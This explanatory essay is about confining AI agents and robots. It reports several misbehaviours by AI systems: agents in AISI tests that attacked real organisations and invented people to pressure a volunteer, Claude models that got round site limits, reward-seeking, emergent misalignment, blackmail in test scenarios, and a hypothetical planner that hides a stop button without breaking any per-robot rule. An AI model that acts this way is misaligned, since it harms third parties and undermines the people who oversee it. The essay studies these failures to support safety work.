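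In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave AI agents a difficult computer-security exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. The agents were supposed to work inside a simulated network, but they also had internet access, and AISI had arranged for the developers' misuse filters to be switched off. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent offered harmful code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure a volunteer into accepting it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

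Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Mythos 5, or 21% of them, and the other was among the 35 that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs weren't fully independent, because some agents found and used material that earlier agents had left online.

AISI concluded that the agents took these actions to complete the task. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone, or not to. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to infer that there was no permitted solution. But agents also broke the rules in runs where a permitted solution was available.

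AISI then replayed the scenario to find out why. It told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks didn't fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). When the researchers asked the model whether going ahead would be harmful, it often said yes. In its written reasoning during the task, it wrongly concluded that the targets were simulated. It never mistook simulated targets for real ones.

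If the model had simply been confused, it would probably have made mistakes in both directions. AISI calls the pattern motivated reasoning, meaning that the model's reasoning favours conclusions that let it continue. AISI also cautions that written reasoning can't fully show what caused the model's actions.

This behaviour varies a lot between models. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. So training can apparently make a large difference. But newer models aren't always better. AISI (2026) found in September that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

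On 9 October Anthropic reported a broader set of incidents from its internal tests and everyday use. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic describes most of them as persistence, meaning that the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. For example, when a university's online tool returned an error, a Claude model exploited a flaw in the server to finish its calculation.

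Other incidents in the same report look more like mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before submitting a form, but submitted it because it expected another confirmation page. In another run, it sent the police a false tip about a murder, apparently while making up sample text. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

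Part of the cause was misspecified reward. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, some of Anthropic's training environments had rewarded models for getting around the limits on their tools, and the company is now removing or repairing those environments. The fake grasp was the same problem in a far less capable system.

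Serious incidents appear to be rare outside such demanding tests. Anthropic (2026) scanned about 141,000 records of security tests in which Claude might have reached the internet and found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems. It later found a fourth among records that the first scan had missed. The first scan's rate was about one in 47,000, compared with roughly one in five for Mythos 5 in AISI's exercise, so the rate in one setting is evidently a poor guide to the rate in another.

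### Learning to please the grader

An AI model might break rules because it is trying to finish its task, or because it has learned to pursue whatever earns a good score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) calls the second kind of model a reward-seeker and presents a test for it.

A helpful model and a reward-seeker are hard to tell apart because they usually behave alike. Suppose researchers convince a model that its grader prefers one style of computer code, and it starts writing in that style. It might be trying to please the grader, or it might have inferred that users like the style too. So the researchers train the model on invented documents which state that the grader wants one thing and the user or developer wants the opposite, which forces the model to choose between them.

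They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of a training run without safety training. The later versions sided with the grader more often. This shows that ordinary training by reward can push a model toward reward-seeking. But the result comes from one model without the usual safety training, so it doesn't show that the models people use are reward-seekers.

Cheating in training may also spread to other behaviour. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of an experimental model that had learned to exploit flaws in its coding tasks. The model then hid its intentions and sabotaged safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do either, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*.

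In experiments with invented scenarios, Anthropic found that leading AI models sometimes resorted to blackmail or let someone die. It has since reported large improvements on the original blackmail tests.

### From computers to robots

The software agents met the conditions of the coffee robot argument. They planned over many steps, predicted how people would react, and could act across the whole internet. They treated deception as a means to an ordinary goal, although nobody had given them an instinct for power or survival. Their behavior makes it harder to dismiss instrumental harm as merely hypothetical.

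The link to robots is fairly direct because the same families of models now plan robots' actions. GPT-6 Astra and a Claude model both controlled the arm in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. In Alt's tests with a simulated arm, models often pointed out a hazard and then went ahead, similar to what happened in AISI's replays.

But these incidents don't show how often a robot would do such things. AISI had asked its agents to break into a simulated system, whereas a robot that fetches coffee wouldn't be asked to attack anything. AISI had also removed safeguards that customers' models normally have. None of these incidents involved an agent resisting an attempt to shut it down. AISI's agents also didn't try to break out of their test environment, and its staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert.

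A robot also has fewer ways to cause harm than an agent on the internet. If it can't press hard enough to injure anyone, it can't injure them that way to finish its task. A safety filter such as SARA shield would slow or stop a dangerous movement even if the movement would help finish the task. But these measures cover only physical contact. A persistent planner could still move someone's phone, block their way by shutting a door, or tell a worker that an area was clear when it wasn't, and the filter would allow every movement.

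AISI concluded that containment should hold even if the model tests its boundaries. It is now tightening its controls on internet access and adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. For a robot, the same approach would mean locking away the tools it doesn't need and denying its planner access to the safety filter's settings.

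## Can a robot run by a general AI model be kept to repetitive work?

Engineers can limit where such a robot moves, how hard it pushes and which actions it may take. Limiting the model itself to one job is much harder, because the abilities it needs for that job are mixed up with abilities it could use for others.

### What a fixed program leaves out

A welding arm that follows a fixed program cannot plan to hurt anyone, whereas the coffee robot might. The arm's program contains only the positions and speeds for welding one seam.

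Having few possible actions also makes a robot easier to check. A robot with three skills (pick up, move and put down) that takes ten steps per job would have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sequences. At $0.79 per simulated run, the price in the RoboRisk tests, a company could test them all for about $47,000. A household robot with 20 skills and the same number of steps would have 20¹⁰ sequences, about 10 trillion, which would cost about $8 trillion to test. A real check would also have to vary the scene, which would raise both costs, but only the three-skill robot could be affordable to check.

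A fixed program doesn't prevent accidents, but it removes any chance that the robot will work out a harmful way to do its job.

### Why companies want general models anyway

Fixed programs handle variety poorly. A factory that packs 500 products might need 500 gripping routines, and somebody has to write and maintain each one. With a general model, a worker can describe the job in a sentence.

*Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (Song, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways a general AI model can plan a robot's actions. SayCan, an early system, chose from a list of ready-made skills based on how relevant each was to the request and whether the robot could carry it out in the current scene. A model can also write a short program that calls the robot's camera and arm functions, or turn the request into geometric constraints, such as a target position for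 the gripper, which ordinary planning software then uses to find a path.

In September 2026 researchers began to test whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could skip these intermediate steps and choose the arm's movements itself. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the model 42 simulated tasks that it had not been trained for, with 50 attempts at each. The model chose where each gripper should go next, and ordinary software converted that into joint movements.

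Astra completed only 22.5% of the attempts, but it outscored all 40 specialised robot models on the public leaderboard. The best of those, DM0.5, scored 19.3%. Astra and DM0.5 were good at very different things.

| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coping with changed objects and scenes | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Precise movements | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Long sequences of steps | 8.3% | 19.5% |
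| Remembering earlier events | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |

Astra had a slight advantage in the comparison because it also received a written description of each task and how it would be scored. But the gap on open-ended instructions is probably too large for this to explain. Astra arranged number blocks into the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, while no specialised model succeeded in more than 5%.

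Astra did far better on a separate set of memory tasks. It succeeded in 737 of 800 attempts (92.1%), compared with 60.8% for the best specialised model on the leaderboard, according to *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026). People using different controls had scored 90.5%.

### Poor at repetition

The same model is much less impressive on a real robot. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, tested Astra on a two-armed robot, with five attempts at each of five tasks. It succeeded in 10 of the 25 attempts. It put a block in a bowl every time, but it never picked up a mango that was too long to grip lengthwise and had a peach in the way.

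After seeing one demonstration of a similar task, Astra succeeded in 20 of 25 attempts. But in the simulated tests by Zhang and colleagues, showing the model one example with pictures lowered its success rate from 22.9% to 17.9%, possibly because it copied positions from a scene with a different layout.

Astra is also slow. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, it took an average of 28 minutes to attempt a task from RoboDojo, the set Zhang and colleagues used. That was more than ten times as long as a family of specialised models needed. Zhu and colleagues cite a test by the chip maker NVIDIA in which Astra succeeded much more often than the robot model π0.5 but took about 285 times as long to respond to each call.

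Robin, by comparison, missed 1.8% of its picks over a million attempts. A warehouse also could not wait several minutes for each parcel. Rivière and Denain warn in *Where Autonomy Works* (2026) that a task that looks solved in a demonstration may still be brittle in use. Their warning applies even more to work repeated thousands of times a day.

A company that needs the same weld a million times has little reason to use a general model. It would choose one if the products, instructions or surroundings kept changing. Whether a robot run by a general model can be kept to repetitive work is therefore mostly a question about tasks like packing or cleaning, which have the same purpose each time but require different movements.

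For some of that work, a company could use the general model only while setting up the robot. Zhang and colleagues had Astra write a program to play the piano with two simulated robot hands, then improve it through practice runs. The program issued new joint commands 20 times a second, far faster than Astra could have issued them itself. A factory could have a model write a program for a packing arm in the same way, have engineers check the finished program, and then disconnect the model. Like a welding robot, the arm would then be unable to form new plans. The engineers' check matters because programs written by AI models can contain unsafe sequences of actions or ignore physical constraints, as Song and colleagues warn.

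If the work varies too much for a finished program, the model has to stay connected, and somebody has to confine it.

### Limiting what the robot can reach

The most dependable limits are those on the robot's body and workspace, because they apply no matter what the model outputs. In simulated tests by Zhang and colleagues, the software rejected any target outside a fixed box around each arm and returned an error without moving anything.

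But keeping a robot inside a box does not prevent accidents within it. When Astra tried to add a block to a tower, it knocked the tower over on the way. The same researchers had to stop their tests on real robots because the model repeatedly commanded unsafe movements, some of which damaged the equipment, though nobody was hurt. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, Astra knocked over a whole shelf while swapping the fruit and the vegetables on it. The software checked that the arm could make each movement, but not whether it would hit anything.

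Better collision checks would prevent many of these accidents, but they would not keep the robot to one job. An arm with a metre of reach could pack boxes, stir paint or drop a phone in a bucket without leaving its workspace.

Controlling what is in the workspace restricts a robot more effectively. If an arm can reach only parcels and carts, it can do little except move them, however general its model is. A company that wants a general model to do narrow work should probably start with this approach. It fails when someone leaves a box cutter on the conveyor belt, and it is hardly practical for a household robot on wheels, which works among everything the family owns.

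### Granting permission for one task at a time

The rule of least privilege in computer security is that a program should hold only the permissions it needs for its current job. Zhu and colleagues apply this rule to robots in their safety system, LEASH. The planner has no standing permission to move the arm. Each approval is a "lease" that covers only the current task, action or operation, and the robot's software enforces the lease.

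A packing robot might get a lease to move one box from the belt to a trolley. It would have no lease to open a drawer. It also couldn't store up permissions for later, so a harmful plan with many steps would need approval at every step.

A checker that judges each step separately can miss a series of harmless steps that adds up to something harmful. For example, it might approve moving a trolley, closing a door and stacking some boxes, which together could block a fire exit. LEASH partly addresses this by showing the checker the robot's last five actions, but no earlier ones.

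The checker also makes mistakes. For Astra and its sister model GPT-6.1 Sol, more than 99.9% of the proposals approved while they were working were safe. That is a very good result in a test full of hazards, but at a rate just above 99.9%, a robot that needed 1,000 approvals a day would have almost one unsafe action approved each day.

People are not necessarily a better check. When a planner in these tests asked for clarification or permission, the researchers always sent the same reply, that it could proceed, to keep the tests comparable. The automatic checks still applied. But a supervisor who has to answer 200 such requests in a shift could easily start approving every one.

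Permissions also depend on the security of the software that stores them. Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, points out that connecting a general model to a robot requires only software that passes camera data to the model and commands back to the robot. Users would presumably have to approve the connection, but an intruder might be able to exploit it. An intruder who could rewrite the list of permissions could give the robot a new job without changing the model.

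### Training a small model for one job

A model trained only to do its repetitive job would need fewer permissions. Companies already use models like this, including Robin's pick predictor. But a small model trained this way may not learn its job well.

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) demonstrated this with an artificial puzzle. A neural network was given a row of zeros and ones and had to work out whether 16 particular digits included an odd number of ones. The researchers trained 40 networks on this question alone, and none had learned to answer it after 2 billion examples. They then trained 40 networks on the same question together with four easier ones, each about a different four of the 16 digits. Of these networks, 27 learned the hard question, most of them within 200 million examples.

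The easier questions helped because a network that has learned to compute whether each group of four is odd or even can combine those four answers. Without the easier questions, it has to learn the whole pattern at once.

If real skills build on one another in this way, a robot might need to practise with hundreds of objects before it could reliably handle one awkward object, and it would then be able to handle the others too. But Michaud and colleagues describe their puzzle as fairly contrived. They note that developers can train many specialised models on data from a single field, and that a self-driving car doesn't need to learn from a huge library of text.

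Developers can instead start with a large general model and make a smaller one from it for a single job. In *distillation*, they train a small model to imitate the large one's answers on that job. In *pruning*, they delete parts of the large model and train what remains to recover its performance on that job.

Michaud and colleagues found that skills often overlap within a network, so pruning may not separate them cleanly. They pruned small networks as far as they could while keeping one skill, but a little extra training could often partly restore a skill they had meant to remove. When they added a penalty during training that pushed whole groups of connections towards zero, these small networks kept the wanted skill and the researchers could no longer restore the other.

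They also pruned a language model with about a billion parameters to specialise it in Python, a programming language. For a given size and amount of training data, pruning worked better than distillation or training from scratch. But after some further training, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed to matter least for Python, so the model apparently had no separate set of parts for Python.

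Michaud and colleagues did not test what else the pruned language models could still do, which is the most important question for safety. A company could easily produce a small model that packs boxes well and assume it can do nothing else, even though the company has only measured its packing.

Even a truly narrow model may not recognise that a situation falls outside its job, and it still leaves people to clear the jams.

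### Removing what the model knows

Developers could also try to remove dangerous knowledge from a general model and leave the rest. They can filter the training data so the model never learns it, or they can try to make a trained model forget it, which researchers call *unlearning*.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering training data to remove knowledge related to biological weapons. They made a list of suspicious terms and removed every document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the main training data. In another version, a small AI model reviewed some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The researchers then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on what remained.

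The filtered models did poorly on questions about the removed topics and as well as an unfiltered model on everything else. The researchers then trained them on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens, or pieces of text, and the models remained substantially resistant to learning it. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training.

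That makes filtering far more durable than unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues say current unlearning methods are vulnerable to attack, can damage a model's other abilities and are hard to evaluate.

But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. When the researchers gave their models a relevant passage, the models answered the questions well. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of chosen topics, prevented this. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

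Filtering suits biological weapons because making one requires specialised knowledge, whereas hitting someone with a robot arm requires almost none. The arm needs the person's location to hit them, and it needs the same information to avoid them.

Removing knowledge of hazards could even make a household robot more dangerous. A planner that had never learned that bleach and acid produce chlorine gas could not deliberately gas anyone with them, but it might mix them while cleaning a bathroom. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies that offer some evidence of a similar problem in language models. Developers filtered toxic and harmful text out of the training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. The researchers who ran the studies speculated that a model sometimes has to understand harmful behaviour.

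### When narrow training spreads

Many companies would rather take a general model and give it some extra training on their own work, called *fine-tuning*. This makes the model better at one job without removing its other abilities, and it can change how the model behaves outside that job.

Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered this in *Emergent Misalignment*, work that *Nature* published in 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples. In each, a user asked for help and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The examples had nothing to do with violence or power. Yet when the researchers asked the fine-tuned model a selected set of unrelated questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to those questions.

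In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. The model learned to write the same insecure code, but its other answers stayed normal. This suggests that the apparent deception in the original examples, rather than the insecure code itself, probably caused the change in the model's other answers.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI later examined affected models and found patterns of internal activity that resembled those for morally dubious characters. The researchers could increase or reduce the bad behaviour by strengthening or weakening these patterns. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to restore the model.

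This fix takes little work, but somebody first has to notice the problem. A company that fine-tuned a model on its packing records would probably test it only on packing. If the records included workers who hid damaged goods or skipped safety checks, the model might learn more than how to pack. This is a guess, since the experiments measured text answers and not a robot's movements, but the risk is still a good reason to test a fine-tuned model on more than its job.

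### Robotaxis and the moving boundary

Robotaxis are probably the best real example of a capable machine that its makers confine to one job and one area. They carry passengers, and their operators decide which streets they may use, at what speeds and in what weather.

This can work very well. In a peer-reviewed study, Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for the robotaxi company Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused a suspected serious injury or a death. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but the differences are large.

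A limited area helps because engineers can map the streets in detail and test the car on the junctions it will meet, but this doesn't prepare the car for everything that can happen there. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a rival company. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). Like the forklift that killed a worker in 2015, the robotaxi had stopped and then moved again with a person underneath. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month.

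Operators also have a strong reason to enlarge the permitted area, since more streets bring more customers. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix's suburbs in 2020, added San Francisco and Los Angeles, and began carrying passengers on freeways in late 2025. Each step may have been justified, but a safety record from city streets provides fairly little evidence about crashes at freeway speed, so an operator has to collect new evidence each time it expands the area.

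### Narrow robots in a team

Companies could build many robots that each do one thing instead of one robot that can do everything. People might be less likely to lose control of a collection of narrow tools than of a general system, an idea that the researcher Eric Drexler set out in 2019 and that Michaud and colleagues mention.

Whether a group of single-purpose robots can be kept to repetitive work depends on what coordinates them. On a traditional production line, each robot starts on a fixed schedule, and the line can do only the tasks its robots were built for. If a general AI model directs the robots, they can do many things together that no single robot could.

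Galbot, a robotics company, tested a small team of this kind in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). Astra supervised π0.5, which proposed short movements for Astra to accept or correct. The pair succeeded in 48% of attempts on a selection of the RoboDojo tasks and used about 12 million tokens per attempt, compared with 23 million when Astra controlled the arm directly. Companies will probably want to build more such teams, because working with a more skilled controller made the general planner both more useful and cheaper to run.

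Isola expects general models to be able to use almost any internet-connected robot this way, without new motors or sensors. A factory arm that does only one job today could become a tool for a general model after a software update. This could happen without its makers doing anything wrong or knowing about it.

Using a team of robots also makes harm harder to spot. Suppose a delivery robot may leave boxes anywhere in a corridor, and a cleaning robot may move boxes up against the wall. A general model coordinates them with the goal of keeping a conveyor running, and the conveyor's stop button is on that wall. The model could have the delivery robot leave boxes near the button and the cleaning robot stack them in front of it, without either robot breaking a rule. The people who approved each robot would find nothing wrong with what it did.

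Somebody has to be responsible for what the robots do together. The simplest precaution is to keep a single-purpose robot off any network where a general model could command it. If it has to be connected, it should accept only a short list of orders, and the list should be stored where the model can't change it.

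## Would limits on robots last, and would they delay harm?

A list of permitted orders protects people only as long as the robot's owner doesn't change the list. Owners can also take down a fence, raise a speed limit or fit a stronger motor. Some buyers want a robot because it can hurt people, so rules for safe factory arms don't affect them.

### Robots that people build to kill

Ukraine's army now uses ground robots with guns in ordinary fighting. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line* (Noone, 2026) describes a five-man Russian squad that hid in small buildings north of Dobropillya, behind Ukrainian lines. Operators remotely controlled the three aerial drones and two ground vehicles that killed them, and no Ukrainian troops had to come close.

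In *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*, Kirichenko (2026) reports Ukrainian officers' claim that one remote-controlled vehicle with a machine gun held a front-line position for almost six weeks, stopping every 48 hours for maintenance and reloading. In *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, Axe (2026) describes a robot attack that Russian drones defeated. Axe doubts that the defeat will matter much, because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands.

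Many of these robots do dull work, such as carrying supplies to the front and bringing wounded soldiers back. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* puts the total number of missions for August 2026, including combat, above 25,000. But a supply cart could be armed without changing its driving software. Ukrainian developers have built a turret that holds two Kalashnikov rifles and fits on various wheeled and tracked vehicles. They went from the idea to a finished prototype in less than six months, according to *Defence Forces test strike UGVs equipped with two Kalashnikov assault rifles* (2026).

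Programming the robot not to cause harm wouldn't help much here either. A person aims the gun and decides to fire, so the software would have to override the operator, and an army wouldn't buy a robot that did this.

Police have also made a weapon out of a robot designed to keep people away from bombs. In July 2016 a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers and then held out in a college building. After negotiations failed, the police put about a pound of explosive on a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him by remote control and detonated the explosive, killing him. This was apparently the first time American police had deliberately killed someone with a robot.

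In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let the police use robots to kill in extreme cases. After public protests, the board reversed itself a week later and banned such use for the time being. A city can evidently allow or ban this use within days, without any change to the robots.

### The pledge not to arm robots

In October 2022 six robotics organisations, including Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics and Unitree, promised not to arm their mobile general-purpose robots or help others to do so (The Verge, *Robot makers including Boston Dynamics pledge not to weaponize their creations*, 2022). The full pledge, ANYbotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, also commits them to review customers' plans "when possible" and to explore technical features that would make arming a robot harder.

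The pledge has two large gaps. It exempts existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement, and it binds only the companies that signed. Ghost Robotics, which sells four-legged robots to the American military, did not sign. Arms manufacturers have put guns on its robots, and its chief executive at the time, Jiren Parikh, said the company never tries to restrict what customers do with them.

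A company that keeps the promise can still lose track of its robots. The Standard's *How U.S. military funding propelled China's robot dogs* reports that Chinese state television has shown an armed Unitree robot accompanying troops on an exercise. The article doesn't identify who armed it, so it doesn't prove that Unitree broke its word, and Unitree has said its robots are for civilian use. But the company sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025, and reviewing each buyer's intentions would have been a big job.

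The pledge may still do some good. It makes selling a gun mount more awkward for the signatories, and it might deter a hobbyist who would otherwise have asked the manufacturer for technical help. But an army with its own engineers doesn't need that help.

### What governments have agreed

A treaty could bind armies as well as companies, but governments have not agreed on one. In November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with little or no human intervention. They gave government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

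Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains that the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. The UN General Assembly decides by vote, and in October 163 states in one of its committees backed a resolution calling for negotiations. A treaty reached that way would not bind countries that didn't join, which would probably include some of the largest builders of autonomous weapons.

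The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to adopt a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people directly, and restricts the rest. Even that treaty would not cover the machines that killed the squad near Dobropillya, because people were controlling them.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes him giving a narrower version, in which AI may not act autonomously in "major military actions". The narrower version could permit one robot to shoot at one trench, since that is hardly a major military action.

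China's published account is even vaguer. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither side put the agreement Bessent described into a written statement. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

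In February, both countries had also declined to sign a non-binding declaration on military AI that 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in Spain accepted. In The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*, Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans describes governments as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which they want responsible limits but don't want to be limited while their adversaries are not.

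### Why companies want robots that do more

Civilian robot makers face a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a small bakery needs help packing boxes for an hour a day, cleaning for two hours and loading a van for one. Three narrow robots at $20,000 each would cost $60,000 and stand idle for most of the day. One general robot that did all three jobs adequately would be a better buy, even at $40,000. A maker that sells only narrow robots could therefore lose the bakery's business. These prices are invented for illustration.

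The incentive to build general-purpose robots is strongest for homes, small firms and other places where no single task would keep a robot busy all day. Investors expect that market to be huge. Morgan Stanley projects a billion humanoids and a market worth $7.5 trillion by 2050, according to Mint. A forecast 24 years ahead is close to guesswork, but companies are already using such forecasts to raise money.

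### Tools and agents

People who worry about AI have argued since at least 2012 about whether this pull can be resisted. That year Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised researchers who assumed that a very capable AI would be an agent, a system that acts on the world to achieve goals. Karnofsky thought it could instead be a *tool* like Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it to a person, who does the driving.

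Karnofsky's best point was that most software already works like this. A program can search through millions of plans for the best one without carrying any of them out. A robot could likewise show its owner how it would tidy the kitchen and move nothing until the owner agrees. The owner could then reject a plan that involved putting a phone in the sink.

The writer Gwern Branwen replied in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that agents would be more useful than tools, because waiting for a person is slow and expensive. They would also become more intelligent, because a system that can act can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use its computing time.

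The first of these arguments is very strong when applied to robots. If a person took two seconds to approve each of the 5 million packages that Amazon's Robin arms have handled in a day, the approvals would take about 2,800 hours, or nearly 350 eight-hour shifts, and Amazon might as well have people sort the parcels. In war, a drone that can recognise its target by itself can continue its attack after the enemy jams its radio link.

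Events since 2016 have mostly supported Gwern's argument. The AI agents that broke into real systems in 2026 took many steps without asking for approval, and GPT-6 Astra can choose a robot arm's movements itself. But Robin also acts without asking for approval, and it only picks up parcels. Gwern's argument explains why people would stop approving each action, but it doesn't establish that they would give every machine broad goals.

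Eric Drexler built on roughly this point in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expected AI to develop as a collection of services, each with a bounded task and limited time and budget. Some of the services would develop new services, so the collection as a whole could learn to do almost anything. Similarly, an aircraft company can design an airliner that none of its employees could design alone. Drexler argued that customers mostly want particular jobs done, and that a job such as designing a wing has an end.

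The weak point is whatever connects the services, because a general AI model that assigns the jobs can plan across all of them. Developers have found that one large model trained on everything often works better than a set of specialised ones. Still, Drexler was partly right about how companies would use such models. For example, when Astra supervises a specialised robot controller, each does a different part of the work.

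In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more capable kind of tool called Scientist AI. One part would produce theories that explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. Both parts would track their uncertainty and have no goals of their own in the world.

Suppose a cleaning robot's camera detects a shape under a blanket, and the data suggest a 90% chance that it is a pile of clothes and a 10% chance that it is a sleeping child. A robot that acted on the most likely explanation would drive over the blanket. A Scientist AI serving as a guardrail would estimate about a 10% chance of serious harm and block the movement. Bengio and colleagues' strongest argument is that a Scientist AI can do this without having goals, so it has no reason to mislead anyone.

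One objection is that a few lines of code could turn a good question-answering system into an agent. A program could ask it which action would sell the most parcels, carry out that action and ask again. Bengio's proposal therefore needs rules about who may connect the system and what they may connect it to. He started a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. LEASH already gives a small AI model a similar job on a robot, although its safety score comes from an ordinary model and is not the carefully calibrated probability that Bengio wants.

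Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, proposed in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* that people should not build AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Systems with only one or two of these properties would still be allowed under suitable safety rules. Robin would easily qualify because it is autonomous but narrow. An unsupervised household robot with a very capable general model might not.

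Gwern's argument is about what wins in open competition. Aguirre answers that governments can change the terms of that competition, as they already do with drugs and aircraft. He would cap the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, and make companies strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties. He thinks governments could enforce a cap because only a few companies make the most advanced chips.

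Governments have not adopted this plan, and American politicians disagree about it. VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for a pause in advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, while Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Aguirre's boundary would be hard to enforce for robots because a company could sell a robot that asks permission before each task and later remove that step with an update.

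### How long a delay would last

If some companies hold back, the length of the delay depends on which others carry on. In an invented example, four developers could each sell a robot that does any household chore. Developer A could do so in January 2027, and B, C and D could follow 6, 12 and 36 months after A.

| Who holds back | First robot on sale | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | January 2027 | None |
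| A | July 2027 | 6 months |
| A and B | January 2028 | 12 months |
| A, B and C | January 2030 | 36 months |
| A, C and D | July 2027 | 6 months |

The delay equals how far the fastest developer still working is behind the leader. If everyone except B stops, the delay is at most six months, and stopping C and D as well as the leader does not lengthen it. A wider agreement therefore helps only if it includes the companies near the front.

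The calculation assumes that B works at the same speed whatever A does. B might speed up, because it would gain A's customers and perhaps some of its engineers. Or it might slow down, because followers learn from leaders. The Standard reports that Unitree based its most successful robot dogs on openly published research funded by the US Army. One of the researchers, Ben Katz, said the dimensions of Unitree's Go series were almost identical "to the millimeter" to those of a robot he had helped to develop. If the leaders stopped publishing as well as selling, a follower like Unitree might take longer than its current lag to match them.

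Controls on computing hardware can also slow a developer that refuses to stop. If the developer needs six months of computing with a full supply of chips but can get only a third of them, the same work takes 18 months. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced AI chips for other reasons, and in November it tightened the rules on renting them in overseas data centres.

But a cap on computing becomes less effective over time. Suppose training a dangerous model takes ten times as much computing as the cap allows, and better methods cut the requirement by two-thirds every year. The requirement falls to 3.3 times the cap after one year and 1.1 times after two, and a few weeks later the developer can train the model legally. To prevent this, the government would have to keep lowering the cap, which would restrict more and more harmless uses. Chip controls also do little about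 models that people have already downloaded, since running a model on one robot takes far less computing than training it.

Holding back software but not hardware could make the eventual problem bigger. If companies sold a million humanoids with narrow software during a five-year pause, an update could turn all of them into general robots overnight. Without the pause, the first general software would have gone to far fewer machines, where engineers could have found its faults.

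### What to do with the time, and what it costs

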